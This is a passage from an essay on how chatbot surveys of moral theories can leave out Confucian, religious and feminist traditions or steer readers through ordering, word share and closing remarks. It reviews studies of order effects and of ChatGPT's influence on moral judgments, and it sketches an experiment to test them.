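Rosemont and Ames (2016), in *Confucian Role Ethics*, reply that Aristotelians can describe a virtue such as courage without mentioning anybody else, which Confucians would never do. In their view, a person has no self beyond her roles and relationships. She becomes good by living well as a daughter, by the standard of that role itself, and then extending what she has learned to other people. When they translated the *Analects*, they found many passages about people in roles and none that described those people as free or autonomous. Connolly reports further support from Chen Lai, who found that the Chinese term for virtuous character never occurs in the *Analects*, Mencius or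 Xunzi, whereas the term for virtuous conduct occurs in all three. Van Norden would answer that a thinker can have a concept without having a word for it.

Role ethics has trouble with bad roles. *Role Ethics and Criticism*, a blog post, considers a simple version in which people should just be like others in the same role. If most fathers in a society were cruel, this version would imply that fathers there should be cruel. Rosemont and Ames hold that one can be a good or a bad parent, so they need some standard beyond what parents usually do. Humaneness is an obvious candidate, but using it brings their view closer to virtue ethics. Connolly thinks the two readings might be compatible, since a virtue could take a different form in each role.

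The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of "virtue ethics" that people in this dispute tend to confuse. Confucians certainly discuss ethics mainly in terms of admirable qualities, so they are virtue ethicists in the broad sense. In the narrower sense, virtue ethics is the theory that character explains which acts are right, a rival to theories that start from rules or results. The early Confucians wrote too little about what makes acts right for anyone to say which of these theories they held.

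Other scholars put Confucian ethics elsewhere. Lee Ming-huei considers it a form of deontology. Chenyang Li has compared it to care ethics, although Daniel Star objects that Confucians focus on roles that different people can fill, such as "elder brother", while care ethicists focus on particular people. A former student of Ames, commenting on the blog post *Role ethics as virtue ethics?*, recalls seeing Confucius classed only as a deontologist in introductions to ethics, because he was concerned with duties. Readers can't learn what Confucian ethics contains from a heading alone if competent scholars can put it under three different ones.

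So even if Van Norden and Ivanhoe are right to classify Confucian ethics as virtue ethics, a survey can't leave it out. Both think Western virtue ethicists have neglected family relationships, and ChatGPT's entry on virtue ethics contains nothing about ritual, parents or how duties differ between relationships. Rosemont and Ames similarly complain that scholars comparing the traditions often report that Confucius lacks something Aristotle has, but hardly ever that Aristotle lacks an account of ritual.

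### Confucian ethics in medicine

Medical ethics shows what happens when one tradition's list becomes the standard for another. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. They regard these as part of a common morality shared by everyone who takes morality seriously. Scholars in Hong Kong objected that Confucians also recognise duties of filial devotion and think governments should help people fulfil them. Childress and Beauchamp answered that this kind of diversity is "certainly within the bounds" of their principles.

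Jecker and Chung (2025), in *Lessons from li*, think this answer reveals an imbalance, because Confucian ethics is judged by the four principles and nobody does the reverse. They attribute the imbalance partly to who writes about bioethics. In one study they cite, 59% of 4,029 articles published in nine bioethics journals between 1990 and 2003 came from the United States. These figures are old, and an author's country doesn't determine what the author thinks, but they make the imbalance unsurprising.

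Their examples show how a tradition can change the questions people ask. On abortion, a utilitarian such as Peter Singer asks whether the fetus can suffer, and a Kantian asks whether it has the capacity to reason or belongs to a kind that does. Many Confucians would ask about the fetus's place in a family, because they think a person's moral worth comes from relationships and grows as the person takes part in them. Jecker and Chung criticise the World Health Organization's 2022 guidelines on abortion care for discussing the ethics only in terms of individual rights.

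If people achieve personhood by cultivating virtue, as this view holds, some people will have less personhood than others. Jecker and Chung quote two Confucian scholars who write that people who don't cultivate virtue are "little different" from animals. A Kantian would object strongly on behalf of someone with a severe intellectual disability. A fair description of Confucian ethics would include this objection as well as the appealing emphasis on families.

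Jecker and Chung propose that international guidelines should include values from many traditions, and that bioethicists should practise *li* with each other by showing everyday courtesy and respect. The case for including more traditions is stronger than their method for doing so. They start by treating East Asian and Western views as equal and then look for compromises, but a compromise has to give some values more weight than others, and *li* isn't a method for deciding which. They concede that their East-West contrast is highly abstract, and mention Amartya Sen's objection that East Asia is itself very diverse.

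Confucian writers disagree about the four principles too. Tan and Neo (2026), in *Revisiting the Confucian Objections to Beauchamp and Childress' Principle*, defend respect for autonomy against the charge that it ignores families. *Re-envisioning Autonomy from a Confucian Viewpoint* argues that doctors should consider the family's consent as well as the patient's, and finds a similar idea in Christian bioethics. An entry that summarised the Confucian position as "the family decides" would misrepresent both papers.

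### Divine command theory and the Euthyphro objection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the story of the sheep with Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, in which Euthyphro is on his way to prosecute his own father for murder. Confucius says what a son should do, while Socrates asks what piety is, and the dialogue ends without settling whether Euthyphro should prosecute.

The standard objection to divine command theory comes from a question Socrates asked. In its modern form, the question is whether God forbids cruelty because it is wrong, or whether cruelty is wrong because God forbids it. If God forbids cruelty because it is wrong, the command doesn't explain why it is wrong. If cruelty is wrong only because God forbids it, God had no moral reason to forbid it and could have made it right by commanding it.

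Robert Adams answered this objection in papers from the 1970s and in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999). He identified wrongness with being contrary to the commands of a *loving* God. A loving God would not command cruelty for its own sake, and if some god did, disobeying would not be wrong. Adams compared identifying wrongness in this way to discovering that water is H₂O. People could recognise water before they knew chemistry, and atheists can likewise recognise wrong acts without believing in what makes them wrong.

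Adams didn't think commands make God's love good, since his theory explains obligation and not all value. A critic may object that if God has good reasons to forbid cruelty, those reasons are enough to make it wrong. Adams replied that reasons can make an act bad or foolish without making it a violation of anyone's demand. He thought obligations arise in relationships, where one party can legitimately require something of another and feel wronged by a refusal. This adds to ChatGPT's deontology, in which nobody in particular has laid the rules down, and leads to different verdicts about matters such as worship and the Sabbath. But it depends on the claim that an obligation needs someone to demand it, which Kantians and many others reject.

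Not all theists would accept Adams's protection against cruel commands. The Muslim theologian al-Ash'ari, who died in the 930s, held that lying is bad because God declared it bad, and would be good if God had declared it good. His opponents, the Mu'tazilites, thought reason could discover that some acts are wrong in themselves.

### Natural law in Aquinas

Aquinas also thought that people could discover much of morality by reasoning. In the *Summa Theologiae*, he starts from the principle that people should do and pursue good and avoid evil. He works out what is good for people from their natural inclinations. Like all things, they tend to preserve themselves. Like other animals, they have children and raise them. As rational beings, they seek the truth, including the truth about God, and live together in society. More specific rules follow from these goods but can have exceptions. For example,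 people should normally return what they have borrowed, but not if the owner wants it back to attack the borrower's country.

Aquinas's treatment of theft shows what his theory can add to a survey. He thought material things exist to meet human needs, and that property is a useful human arrangement for managing them. If someone's need is urgent and there is no other remedy, taking what is necessary isn't theft. He also allows a person to take it for a neighbour. In Gilligan's example, Heinz could therefore take the drug for his dying wife without needing an excuse. Jake weighed her life against money, but Aquinas would first ask whether the druggist still has an exclusive claim to the drug.

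Natural law theorists also place great weight on intention. Many would let a doctor give a dying patient enough morphine to control her pain, even if it might shorten her life, but not give the same dose in order to kill her. A utilitarian who expected the same results from both would see no difference between the acts themselves. Some Kantians would agree about the doctor, but would be more likely to talk about the patient's dignity than about the good of being alive.

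The natural law tradition doesn't produce agreement, even within one church. In the 1960s most members of a papal commission on birth control favoured relaxing the Catholic ban on contraception, but Pope Paul VI rejected their advice in 1968 on natural law grounds. Philosophers also disagree about the tradition's foundations. John Finnis thinks people grasp the basic goods directly, without deriving them from facts about human nature, while many older followers of Aquinas think people must know those facts first.

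### One account of Islamic moral reasoning

Muslim jurists consult the Qur'an and reports of what the Prophet said and did. Most Sunni jurists add the consensus of scholars and reasoning by analogy. For example, they extend the ban on wine to other intoxicants because these have the same effect on the mind. When a question has no close analogy in the sources, many jurists consider the purposes of the law.

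Al-Ghazali, a Persian scholar who died in 1111, gave the classic list of these purposes in his book on legal theory, *al-Mustasfa*. He wrote that God's law protects religion, life, intellect, family lineage and property. Within each, a jurist distinguishes between what is necessary, what is merely useful and what is a refinement.

Two of al-Ghazali's cases resemble modern trolley problems. In the first, an invading army shelters behind Muslim prisoners. If the defenders hold their fire, the invaders will overrun the country and kill everyone, including the prisoners. Al-Ghazali allows the defenders to shoot if shooting is necessary, the disaster is certain, and it threatens the whole community. In the second case, a ship will sink with everyone aboard unless the passengers throw one person into the sea. Al-Ghazali forbids this because the danger threatens a limited number of people, not the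 whole community. He adds that there is no reason to choose one passenger over another, and that drawing lots to decide has no basis in the law.

A simple utilitarian would treat the cases alike, because in both everyone dies if nobody acts. A strict deontologist would also treat them alike, and refuse to kill in either. Al-Ghazali treats them differently, and his reasons refer to purposes he thinks God's law has. By the same three checks, his view is not redundant.

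Other Muslim scholars reason differently. Al-Tufi, who died in 1316, held that public welfare could limit how a text applies in social matters, and most jurists thought he went too far. Twelver Shia jurists generally count reason among the sources of law and reject the kind of analogy that Sunni jurists use. Modern councils of jurists disagree about specific cases. In 1986 an international academy of jurists meeting in Amman accepted the complete and irreversible loss of brain function as death. A council that met in Mecca the following year allowed doctors to switch off a ventilator in such cases, but did not count the patient as dead until the heart and breathing had stopped.

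Writing a single entry for religious ethics means picking one side in several old disputes. For example, an entry saying that religious ethicists follow God's commands would describe al-Ash'ari quite well but misdescribe Aquinas and the Mu'tazilites, who thought people could learn a good deal about right and wrong through reason alone. It would also leave out Buddhists, who don't base ethics on a creator's commands.

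### The case for leaving religion out

The best argument for a secular survey is that people of every faith and none use the same chatbot. Anyone can consider an argument about suffering or promises, but advice that rests on the Qur'an gives a Hindu or an atheist no reason to act. Mentioning religion may also look like an attempt to convert people. Those who ask for help after a bereavement may be easily influenced, and people would rightly suspect a company whose chatbot brought up prayer with millions of them. The models tested on the AllFaith benchmark rarely raised religion unprompted, and some users will have been glad of it.

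Robert Audi and Nicholas Wolterstorff debated a similar question about politics in *Religion in the Public Square* (1997). Audi argued that citizens should not support a law that restricts people's conduct unless they have, and are willing to offer, an adequate secular reason for it. He counted a reason as secular if its force doesn't depend on God's existence or religious authority. Laws coerce people, and a Christian who wouldn't want to live under laws that had only a Hindu justification should extend the same consideration to Hindus. Audi also wanted the secular reason to be strong enough to motivate the citizen by itself. Believers could still give their religious reasons, as long as they had secular ones too.

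Audi's principle gives little reason to leave religious views out of a survey, because a survey doesn't coerce anyone or recommend the views it includes. A reader doesn't have to believe in God to learn that Aquinas excused a starving thief. The worry about proselytising is also stronger for personal advice than for a list of theories, because readers expect such a list to include views they reject.

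The appeal to shared reasons is also ambiguous. If it means reasons that everyone accepts, it excludes the usual three theories too, since about two-thirds of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey endorsed no form of consequentialism. If it means reasons that people can assess without first adopting a faith, it excludes less than its supporters may expect. People can assess Confucius's view of the sheep case without any faith. Aquinas's argument about theft mentions divine providence, but a secular reader could restate it as the claim that property rules exist to meet people's needs. Divine command theory and arguments that depend on a particular scripture are harder to restate in secular terms.

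Shared reasons may also be too general to help with a hard case. Wong (2025), in *Cosmopolitanism's Uneasy Relationship with Pluralism*, argues that looking for overlap between different outlooks has serious limits for handling concrete moral problems. He proposes a toolkit of values, partly inspired by the Confucian idea of doing what is appropriate to the circumstances.

Wolterstorff's main objection to Audi was that Audi's principle is unfair to believers. Many religious people think they ought to decide questions of justice by their faith. A rule requiring them to find other reasons would make them set aside what they consider a duty, and most secular citizens face no similar demand. He also pointed out that people notice religious reasons immediately but can easily overlook a comprehensive secular outlook. Similarly, a reader of a survey would probably ask why its list included Islamic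 ethics, but might never ask why it included utilitarianism.

Audi could answer that most believers also have secular reasons for their political views, and that his principle protects them from other people's religions. This is a good defence of restraint in lawmaking, but it doesn't make a secular list neutral between believers and unbelievers, because the list still favours one kind of reason. Jecker and Chung quote critics who compare Western bioethicists to Christian missionaries bringing good news to the developing world. The comparison is harsh, but secular moralists can try to convert people too.

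A secular list can still be a sensible choice. Someone drafting a policy for a public hospital may want only arguments that the hospital could give to any patient, and a survey labeled as secular would serve her well. The same list is misleading under the title "the main ethical theories". A Catholic student who reads it could easily conclude that her church offers only commands, and not learn that Aquinas gave arguments for his ethical views.

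## Testing whether order, length and closing remarks steer readers

A list of moral theories that includes every tradition it should can still favour one by putting it first, giving it more space, raising objections only to the others, or ending with a remark that supports it. Anyone can record these features from the text, but testing whether they change what readers think requires an experiment on readers.

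### What to record in each survey

The simplest record lists which theory comes first, which comes last, and how many words each one gets. An equal share is 33% of the words with three theories and 20% with five. Coders should count the words in definitions, applications and objections separately, because most of a theory's equal share might be criticism.

For less obvious features, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a coding scheme of 38 techniques in seven categories, built to find political slant in models' answers. "Selective presentation" is the paper's other name for just one of these, cherry-picking, which means giving only the facts that support one side. Several others are more useful for surveys of moral theories, and the table adapts six of them.

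| Technique in the scheme | What to record in a survey of theories |
|---|---|
| Emphasis manipulation | Each theory's share of the words |
| Structural placement | Which theories come first and last, and which are in the middle |
| Positive-to-negative ratio | The number of strengths and objections for each theory |
| Undercutting by conjunction | Whether the "but" comes after a theory's strengths or after its weaknesses |
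| Hedge rate | How often words such as "arguably" qualify the claims of each theory |
| Asymmetric skepticism | Whether only some theories have to answer objections |

The word "but" can undercut a theory in a way that is easy to miss. "Utilitarians count everyone's welfare equally, but they might sacrifice an innocent person" makes the same two points as "Utilitarians might sacrifice an innocent person, but they count everyone's welfare equally". However, the first version leaves the reader with the objection, and the second with the strength.

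Leaving out objections may influence readers more than the order of clauses does. Suppose an overview of moral theories includes the objections that consequentialists might punish the innocent and that deontologists can be rigid, but none to virtue ethics. A newcomer could easily conclude that virtue ethics has no serious problems, although critics have long complained that it gives too little guidance about what to do.

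Phan and colleagues observe that each technique may be defensible by itself and that the bias shows only across many answers. This is especially true of order, because some theory has to come first. If 190 out of 200 surveys put consequentialism first, that would be a pattern, but a single survey that does so is very little evidence of one.

Phan and colleagues' scheme needs some changes before it is used on moral theories. They gave models matching requests on 50 pairs of political subjects, such as an argument that socialism is bad and an argument that capitalism is bad. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged how evenly each pair of answers treated the two subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% and GPT-5.5 itself scored 38%, where a higher score means more even treatment. These figures come from requests for one-sided writing, so they don't measure how even a survey would be. The researchers also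 score helpfulness, and they lower that score when a model presents both sides without a resolution, which is what someone who asks for a survey wants. They also count "false balance", or equal time for unequal arguments, as a fault, so equal word counts are not always fair.

Closing remarks are the hardest feature to code, because a sentence can sound balanced and still decide the question. "Whatever you choose, try to reduce suffering while respecting everyone's rights" mentions concerns of both consequentialists and deontologists. But it makes reducing suffering the goal and rights a limit on how to pursue it, and it leaves out virtue ethics. ChatGPT's answer about the doctor ended similarly, by proposing to judge theories by whether they promote human flourishing.

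Coders can test a closing remark by each reading it without the rest of the survey and guessing which theory's supporters would be most likely to write it, or which choice it recommends. If their guesses agree much more often than they would by chance, the remark favours that theory or choice. "These theories disagree about this case" would probably pass, but the sentence about suffering and rights would probably fail.

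### The order of cases

Some experiments vary the order of the cases that people judge, and others vary the order of the sources that people consult. Both provide only indirect evidence about whether the order of theories matters in a list of moral theories.

The best-known research on cases uses versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, someone can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a person into its path. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases like these to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, varying the order. People were more likely to judge the two versions morally equivalent if they read the footbridge version first. The order affected the philosophers about as much as the comparison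 groups.

The order of cases also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. It changed their support for a principle about moral luck and for the doctrine of double effect, which here means that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. It did not change their support for a principle about acts and omissions. Among non-philosophers, that was the only one of the three principles for which order changed support. Schwitzgebel and Cushman treat the evidence about principles as tentative.

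These findings bear on the expertise defence. As Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains, some philosophers had argued that experiments on untrained people don't show that experts' intuitions are unreliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this defence under conditions that favoured it in a follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. The delay did not reduce the order effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or among those who reported having a stable opinion beforehand.

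So knowing the theories well may not protect a reader from the effects of order. But the most likely explanation for the trolley results is that people try to be consistent. After refusing to push a man off a bridge, they feel some pressure to refuse to divert the trolley too. People reading a survey of moral theories don't usually judge consequentialism before they read about deontology, so they may have no earlier judgment to be consistent with.

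### The order of sources

Two experiments on AI summaries come closer to what happens when people read a chatbot's answer, though neither is about ethics. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Some pages had an AI summary at the top, some in the middle, and some had none. Each summary emphasised only benefits or only harms. The results below it were a mix of favourable, unfavourable and neutral items in random order.

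The researchers had predicted that a summary at the top would influence people's attitudes to the issue, what they intended to do, and which policies they supported more than one in the middle would. Only the prediction about attitudes held (p = .021), and the effect was small, with placement accounting for about 0.4% of the variation in attitudes (partial eta squared = .004). Moving a summary of harms from the middle to the top shifted attitudes by 0.26 points on a six-point scale, in the direction of the summary. For a summary of benefits, the shift was 0.15 points, which could easily have been chance.

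Whether people saw a summary made more difference than where it appeared. People who saw one shifted about 0.4 points further towards its position than people who saw none. If the same is true of moral theories, leaving a theory out will affect readers more than listing it last.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found a much larger effect of order, but their experiment was about products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Each of the 278 participants read a product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, or the reverse. The researchers made positive and negative versions of the summaries and the sets of reviews. After each step, participants rated their attitude to the product on a five-point scale, and how likely they were to buy it for a friend.

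The main result is that people who read the AI summary first shifted their attitudes towards a source by an average of 0.250 points more on the scale (standard error 0.050). This figure averages over both sources, so it understates the effect on the summary. In a separate analysis of the AI summary alone, the coefficient was 0.503 (standard error 0.064), so the summary was about half a point more influential when people read it before the reviews than after them. The customer reviews had about the same influence in either position.

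The published coefficients imply that putting a summary first added about 0.87 points to its influence if it was negative, but only 0.14 if it was positive. A harsh description of a moral theory might therefore do more harm at the start of a survey than at the end. But this is a guess based on reviews of garbage bags, and people may judge moral theories differently.

The coefficient measures the change immediately after each source, not the final judgment, although Wang and colleagues present the result as evidence that final judgments follow whichever source comes first. Participants also gave a rating at every step. Someone who has already rated a camera "very positive" can't go higher when a favourable summary follows, so the second source sometimes has less room to show an effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because customer reviews did not lose influence by coming second. But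 readers of a survey don't rate each theory as they go, and it is unclear how much of the effect would remain without those ratings.

In both experiments, the source whose position changed argued for one side. A survey is one text from one source, and it presents its theories as alternatives. Readers may discount the first theory because they know others will follow.

### How a short piece of advice changes moral judgments

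Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, studied a model's moral verdicts rather than its surveys of moral theories, but their results suggest how a closing remark might affect readers. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then showed each participant one of these answers before asking about the switch or the footbridge version of the trolley problem.

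Among participants who read ChatGPT's advice about the footbridge dilemma, 63% approved of pushing the man when the advice favoured it and 25% when the advice opposed it. When the researchers attributed the same text to a human moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. Yet 80% of the participants thought they would have made the same judgment without any advice.

These numbers probably overstate the effect on ordinary readers. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who later identified both the adviser and the advice correctly. People who remembered the advice may have been the ones it influenced most. Everyone received advice one way or the other, so the 38-point gap is between opposite recommendations, not between advice and no advice.

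Later studies found similar effects. In two studies with 1,925 participants in total, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice did. It had less influence on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, the original team (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were what persuaded people. They analysed data from 1,269 participants, collected in May 2023. Some participants read the full answer about the footbridge, and others read only the sentence of advice.

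| ChatGPT's answer | Approved when advised to push | Approved when advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| Advice alone | 77% | 23% |

The argument made no detectable difference. This is the most worrying result for surveys, because a closing remark is often just one sentence of advice. If survey readers behave the same way, that sentence could influence them more than the three careful paragraphs before it. But the people in this experiment read nothing that argued the other side, and a reader who has just met three conflicting theories may be harder to sway. The researchers also chose the footbridge version because advice about it had previously influenced people surprisingly strongly.

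Krügel and his co-authors studied an early chatbot. They report that by the time of their second paper, ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley problem and no longer advised either way. In 2023 they had suggested that chatbots should ideally give arguments on both sides, with a caveat, instead of moral advice. That would be an improvement if the overview of arguments doesn't itself steer people, but they did not test whether it does.

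### Why readers may trust a survey more than a verdict

Readers are likely to trust a survey because they can find their own view in it and regard the conclusion as their own. Including objections also makes it look honest. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found communicators who admitted risks or uncertainty more trustworthy than those who mentioned only benefits.

Readers also have few other ways to judge the list. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) draws on research that treats advice from algorithms as a "credence good", a product whose quality the customer can't observe directly. People then judge it by its fluency, its confident tone and the design of the website. A newcomer could easily take a paragraph on each theory as another sign of quality.

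Bertina and Shakeri's paper is conceptual, but it describes an experiment by Howe and colleagues on 50 personal dilemmas from newspaper advice columns. Participants rated ChatGPT's replies as more balanced, more complete and better overall than the columnists' replies. They still preferred to take their own problems to a human, so people can find an answer balanced without being willing to rely on it.

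None of these studies compares readers' trust in a survey of theories with their trust in a verdict, and some readers may well trust a survey less. Someone who asks whether to report a friend and gets three theories might think the chatbot is dodging the question. In the political study by Stray and colleagues, people liked balanced answers slightly less than answers written for their own side. A survey may therefore be more acceptable only than a verdict the reader rejects.

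A slanted answer can also influence people who don't particularly trust it. In the search experiment, moving the summary to the top changed people's attitudes but not their trust in the summary. Participants in the product experiment ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the customer reviews in only about 16% of cases, although it had the larger influence in 27% to 28%. In the 2025 paper by Krügel and colleagues, people who followed ChatGPT's advice gave it less moral authority than others gave the human adviser, but the advice was about equally influential. Warning readers not to trust chatbots may therefore do little about slanted surveys, because many readers are already sceptical and don't notice the influence.

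### An experiment on the order of theories

A search of computer-science preprints found no experiment that changes the order of moral theories in a survey and measures which theory readers prefer. Psychology or education journals may contain one. Until someone finds or runs such an experiment, nobody can say whether coming first or last helps a theory.

The experiment would be fairly cheap, since three theories can appear in only six orders. Researchers would write one paragraph on each theory, with the same number of words, one strength and one objection. They would leave out closing remarks and phrases such as "by contrast" that only make sense in one position. Each participant would read all three paragraphs in a random order, then say which theory they would use to answer the question. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which tests models instead of people, also varies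 the order. It presents every pair of cases in both orders and describes this as standard practice. Madur's study of models' labels apparently did not take this precaution.

The number of readers depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose a third of readers adopt consequentialism when it comes later in the survey and 40% adopt it when it comes first. The number needed in each of two equal groups is approximately:

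n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 1/3 and p₂ is 0.40. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding an effect when none exists, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting an effect of this size if it is real. The researchers therefore need about 815 readers per group.

With 400 readers for each of the six orders, or 2,400 in total, each theory would come first for 800 readers and later for 1,600. The researchers could then test the effect of coming first on each theory separately, since it might help an unfamiliar theory more than a familiar one.

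They could also run a simpler test on all 2,400 readers together by counting how many adopted whichever theory came first. If order has no effect, the expected share is one third, however popular each theory is. Suppose 50% of readers would choose virtue ethics in any order, 30% deontology and 20% consequentialism. Each theory comes first for a third of the readers, so the expected share who choose the first one is (50% + 30% + 20%) ÷ 3, or 33.3%. With 2,400 readers, this test would have 80% power to detect a rise to about 36%. The same count for the last theory would show whether readers favour what they read most recently.

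Some readers will reject all three theories, and the researchers should let them say so. If one in five does, the experiment needs about 3,000 participants to end up with 2,400 choices. It should also use several dilemmas, because an effect found only in the doctor's case might be specific to that case. With eight dilemmas, 50 of the 2,400 readers who choose a theory would see each combination of dilemma and order.

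The researchers should measure more than which theory participants choose. They could ask what the person in the dilemma should do, because a participant might switch theories without changing the verdict. They could also ask participants to list the theories from memory a day later. If participants remember the first theory better but don't prefer it, order affects only what they learn. That is a smaller problem than changing what they believe, but it still matters for a student.

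A separate comparison should test length by giving one theory half of the words instead of a third. If the extra words are additional arguments, any gain might come from the arguments rather than the length. So another version should fill the same space with facts that don't support the theory, such as when its main proponents lived. If both versions draw more readers to the theory, length has an effect of its own.

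To test closing remarks, the researchers could give four groups the same three paragraphs and change only the ending. The first group would get no closing remark, the second a neutral one, the third a sentence that subtly favours one theory, and the fourth an open recommendation of that theory. All four would rate how balanced and trustworthy the answer was. It would be worrying if the subtle remark moved as many readers towards the theory as the open recommendation did, and readers rated the answer as trustworthy as the one with a neutral remark.

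## Checking what the summaries take for granted

A survey can include every tradition in a reference set and still describe them all in the vocabulary of one. The 2026 parody did this when it began all five of its definitions with "Select the action", but most surveys do it less obviously. Writers who have only a line for each view tend to make four assumptions: that a moral theory is a test for right acts, that it is meant for an individual choosing between acts, that theories are rivals which people apply to a case from outside, and that a proper justification is secular and general. Each assumption fits some theories well but misdescribes others.

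### A theory as a test for right acts

An invented but typical summary might read: "According to virtue ethics, an act is morally right if a virtuous person would do it." Some virtue ethicists, including Rosalind Hursthouse, have defended a similar formula. It fits Aristotle's views less well, and it hardly fits those of Elizabeth Anscombe, who helped revive interest in the virtues.

Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, argued, partly on historical grounds, that people should give up the phrases "morally ought" and "morally wrong" if they can. Aristotle could call an act unjust or disgraceful, but he had no general word meaning "forbidden". Jews, Stoics and Christians had a use for one because they believed in a God who makes laws. While Christianity dominated Europe, "ought" came to suggest that a law binds the person. Later philosophers stopped relying on the lawgiver but kept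 the word. Anscombe compares them to people who have abolished and forgotten criminal law and the courts but still call each other "criminal", a word that would keep its force after losing its meaning.

She recommends naming an act's particular fault with a word such as "unjust" or "untruthful". She still thinks it is always unjust to have a court punish a man who is clearly innocent, whatever good might come of it. With other acts, the circumstances matter. Taking a man's machine without permission is normally unjust, but the owner may lose his claim to it if blowing it up would divert a flood.

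Her history is disputable, especially her reading of medieval philosophers, and many atheists think "morally wrong" makes perfect sense. A survey doesn't have to settle this, but it shouldn't define a view in words that some of its best-known supporters reject. A better sentence would be: "Aristotle and many of his followers ask which traits people need in order to live well, and they criticise acts as unjust, cowardly or dishonest." In the doctor's case, readers could then ask whether giving the dose to the child would be unjust to the elderly patient, which is easier to think about than what a virtuous doctor would do.

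### An individual choosing between acts

Suppose a survey includes this advice for the woman whose father has dementia: "Feminist ethicists would advise you to choose the option that respects your own needs as well as your father's." This adds a consideration, but it still presents the decision as one person choosing from a list of options.

Margaret Urban Walker criticises this way of thinking in *Moral Understandings* (2007), calling it the "theoretical-juridical" picture of ethics. In this picture, the philosopher finds the correct principles and uses them to deliver verdicts, like a judge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Ethics and Narrative Ethics* explains that Walker objects to reducing moral reasoning to rigid deductions that ignore people's circumstances. In her alternative, the "expressive-collaborative" picture, people practise morality together by assigning,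 accepting and avoiding responsibilities. According to *Responsibility Ethics, Shared Understandings, and Moral Communities* (2002), she finds the juridical picture in most moral philosophy from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick until feminists began to challenge it. Anscombe, a Catholic with very different aims, also blamed Sidgwick for much of what she disliked in modern ethics.

In a review of Margaret Urban Walker's *Moral Understandings*, Nelson (1999) illustrates the idea with a novel by Arundhati Roy. The police kill Velutha, and Ammu's family banishes her, because the two broke the rules about who may love whom. People in this society tell egalitarian stories about human worth while they assign responsibilities by caste and gender. A survey that asked only whether Ammu acted rightly would leave out those assignments.

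The sentence for the daughter could become: "Feminist ethicists such as Walker would ask who decided that this was your job, and what you, your brothers and your father can fairly expect of one another." Some readers will find this unhelpful because it no longer gives her a recommendation. A fair survey would also mention difficulties with Walker's approach. *Responsibility Ethics, Shared Understandings, and Moral Communities* asks how it would apply to animals, revolutions and basic human rights. Animals can't negotiate over responsibilities, and revolutionaries reject the practices their neighbours share.

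### Rivals applied from outside

Many surveys contain a linking sentence such as "Each of these theories can be applied to your situation to reach a recommendation." That is a fair account of utilitarianism, but narrative ethicists would not describe their own work that way.

Narrative ethicists think people make sense of moral problems through the stories they tell and hear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a version by Joan McCarthy, who writes about medicine. She says every moral situation is unique and general principles can't fully capture it. A decision is justified if it fits the life stories of the people involved. The aim is to open up a discussion, which doesn't have to end in agreement. In the daughter's case, this would mean considering how her father described a good old age before he became ill, and how she and her brothers each tell the story of the past few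 years.

The linking sentence could read, "Utilitarians and Kantians offer principles for deciding, while narrative ethicists start from what each of you says about your life and don't expect a principle to settle the matter." The encyclopedia also reports the worry that narrative methods don't easily justify or guide action. That criticism belongs in the survey too, as long as readers can see that its standard for judging narrative ethics comes from principle-based theories.

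Calling theories rivals can also make them look further apart than they are. Anscombe noticed that none of the best-known English moral philosophers since Sidgwick left room for the view that killing the innocent as a means to an end is always wrong and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. She considered their differences "somewhat trifling" by comparison. She coined "consequentialism" to criticise them, and she included Ross because he allowed that the national interest could outweigh the wrong of condemning an innocent person. Surveys now use her word for one theory on the list and usually put Ross under its opponent, deontology. Her complaint applies less to surveys that mention absolute prohibitions, as many do when they describe Kant. But if all five theories on a list share an assumption, readers who haven't noticed it will still think the list covers a wide range of opinion.

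### Secular and general reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Theory and Bioethics* calls systems such as classical utilitarianism and Kantian deontology "high moral theory". Their supporters try to explain morality with a few abstract principles that don't refer to any particular society's practices. A writer who expects every moral view to take this form has to leave out much of what some views contain.

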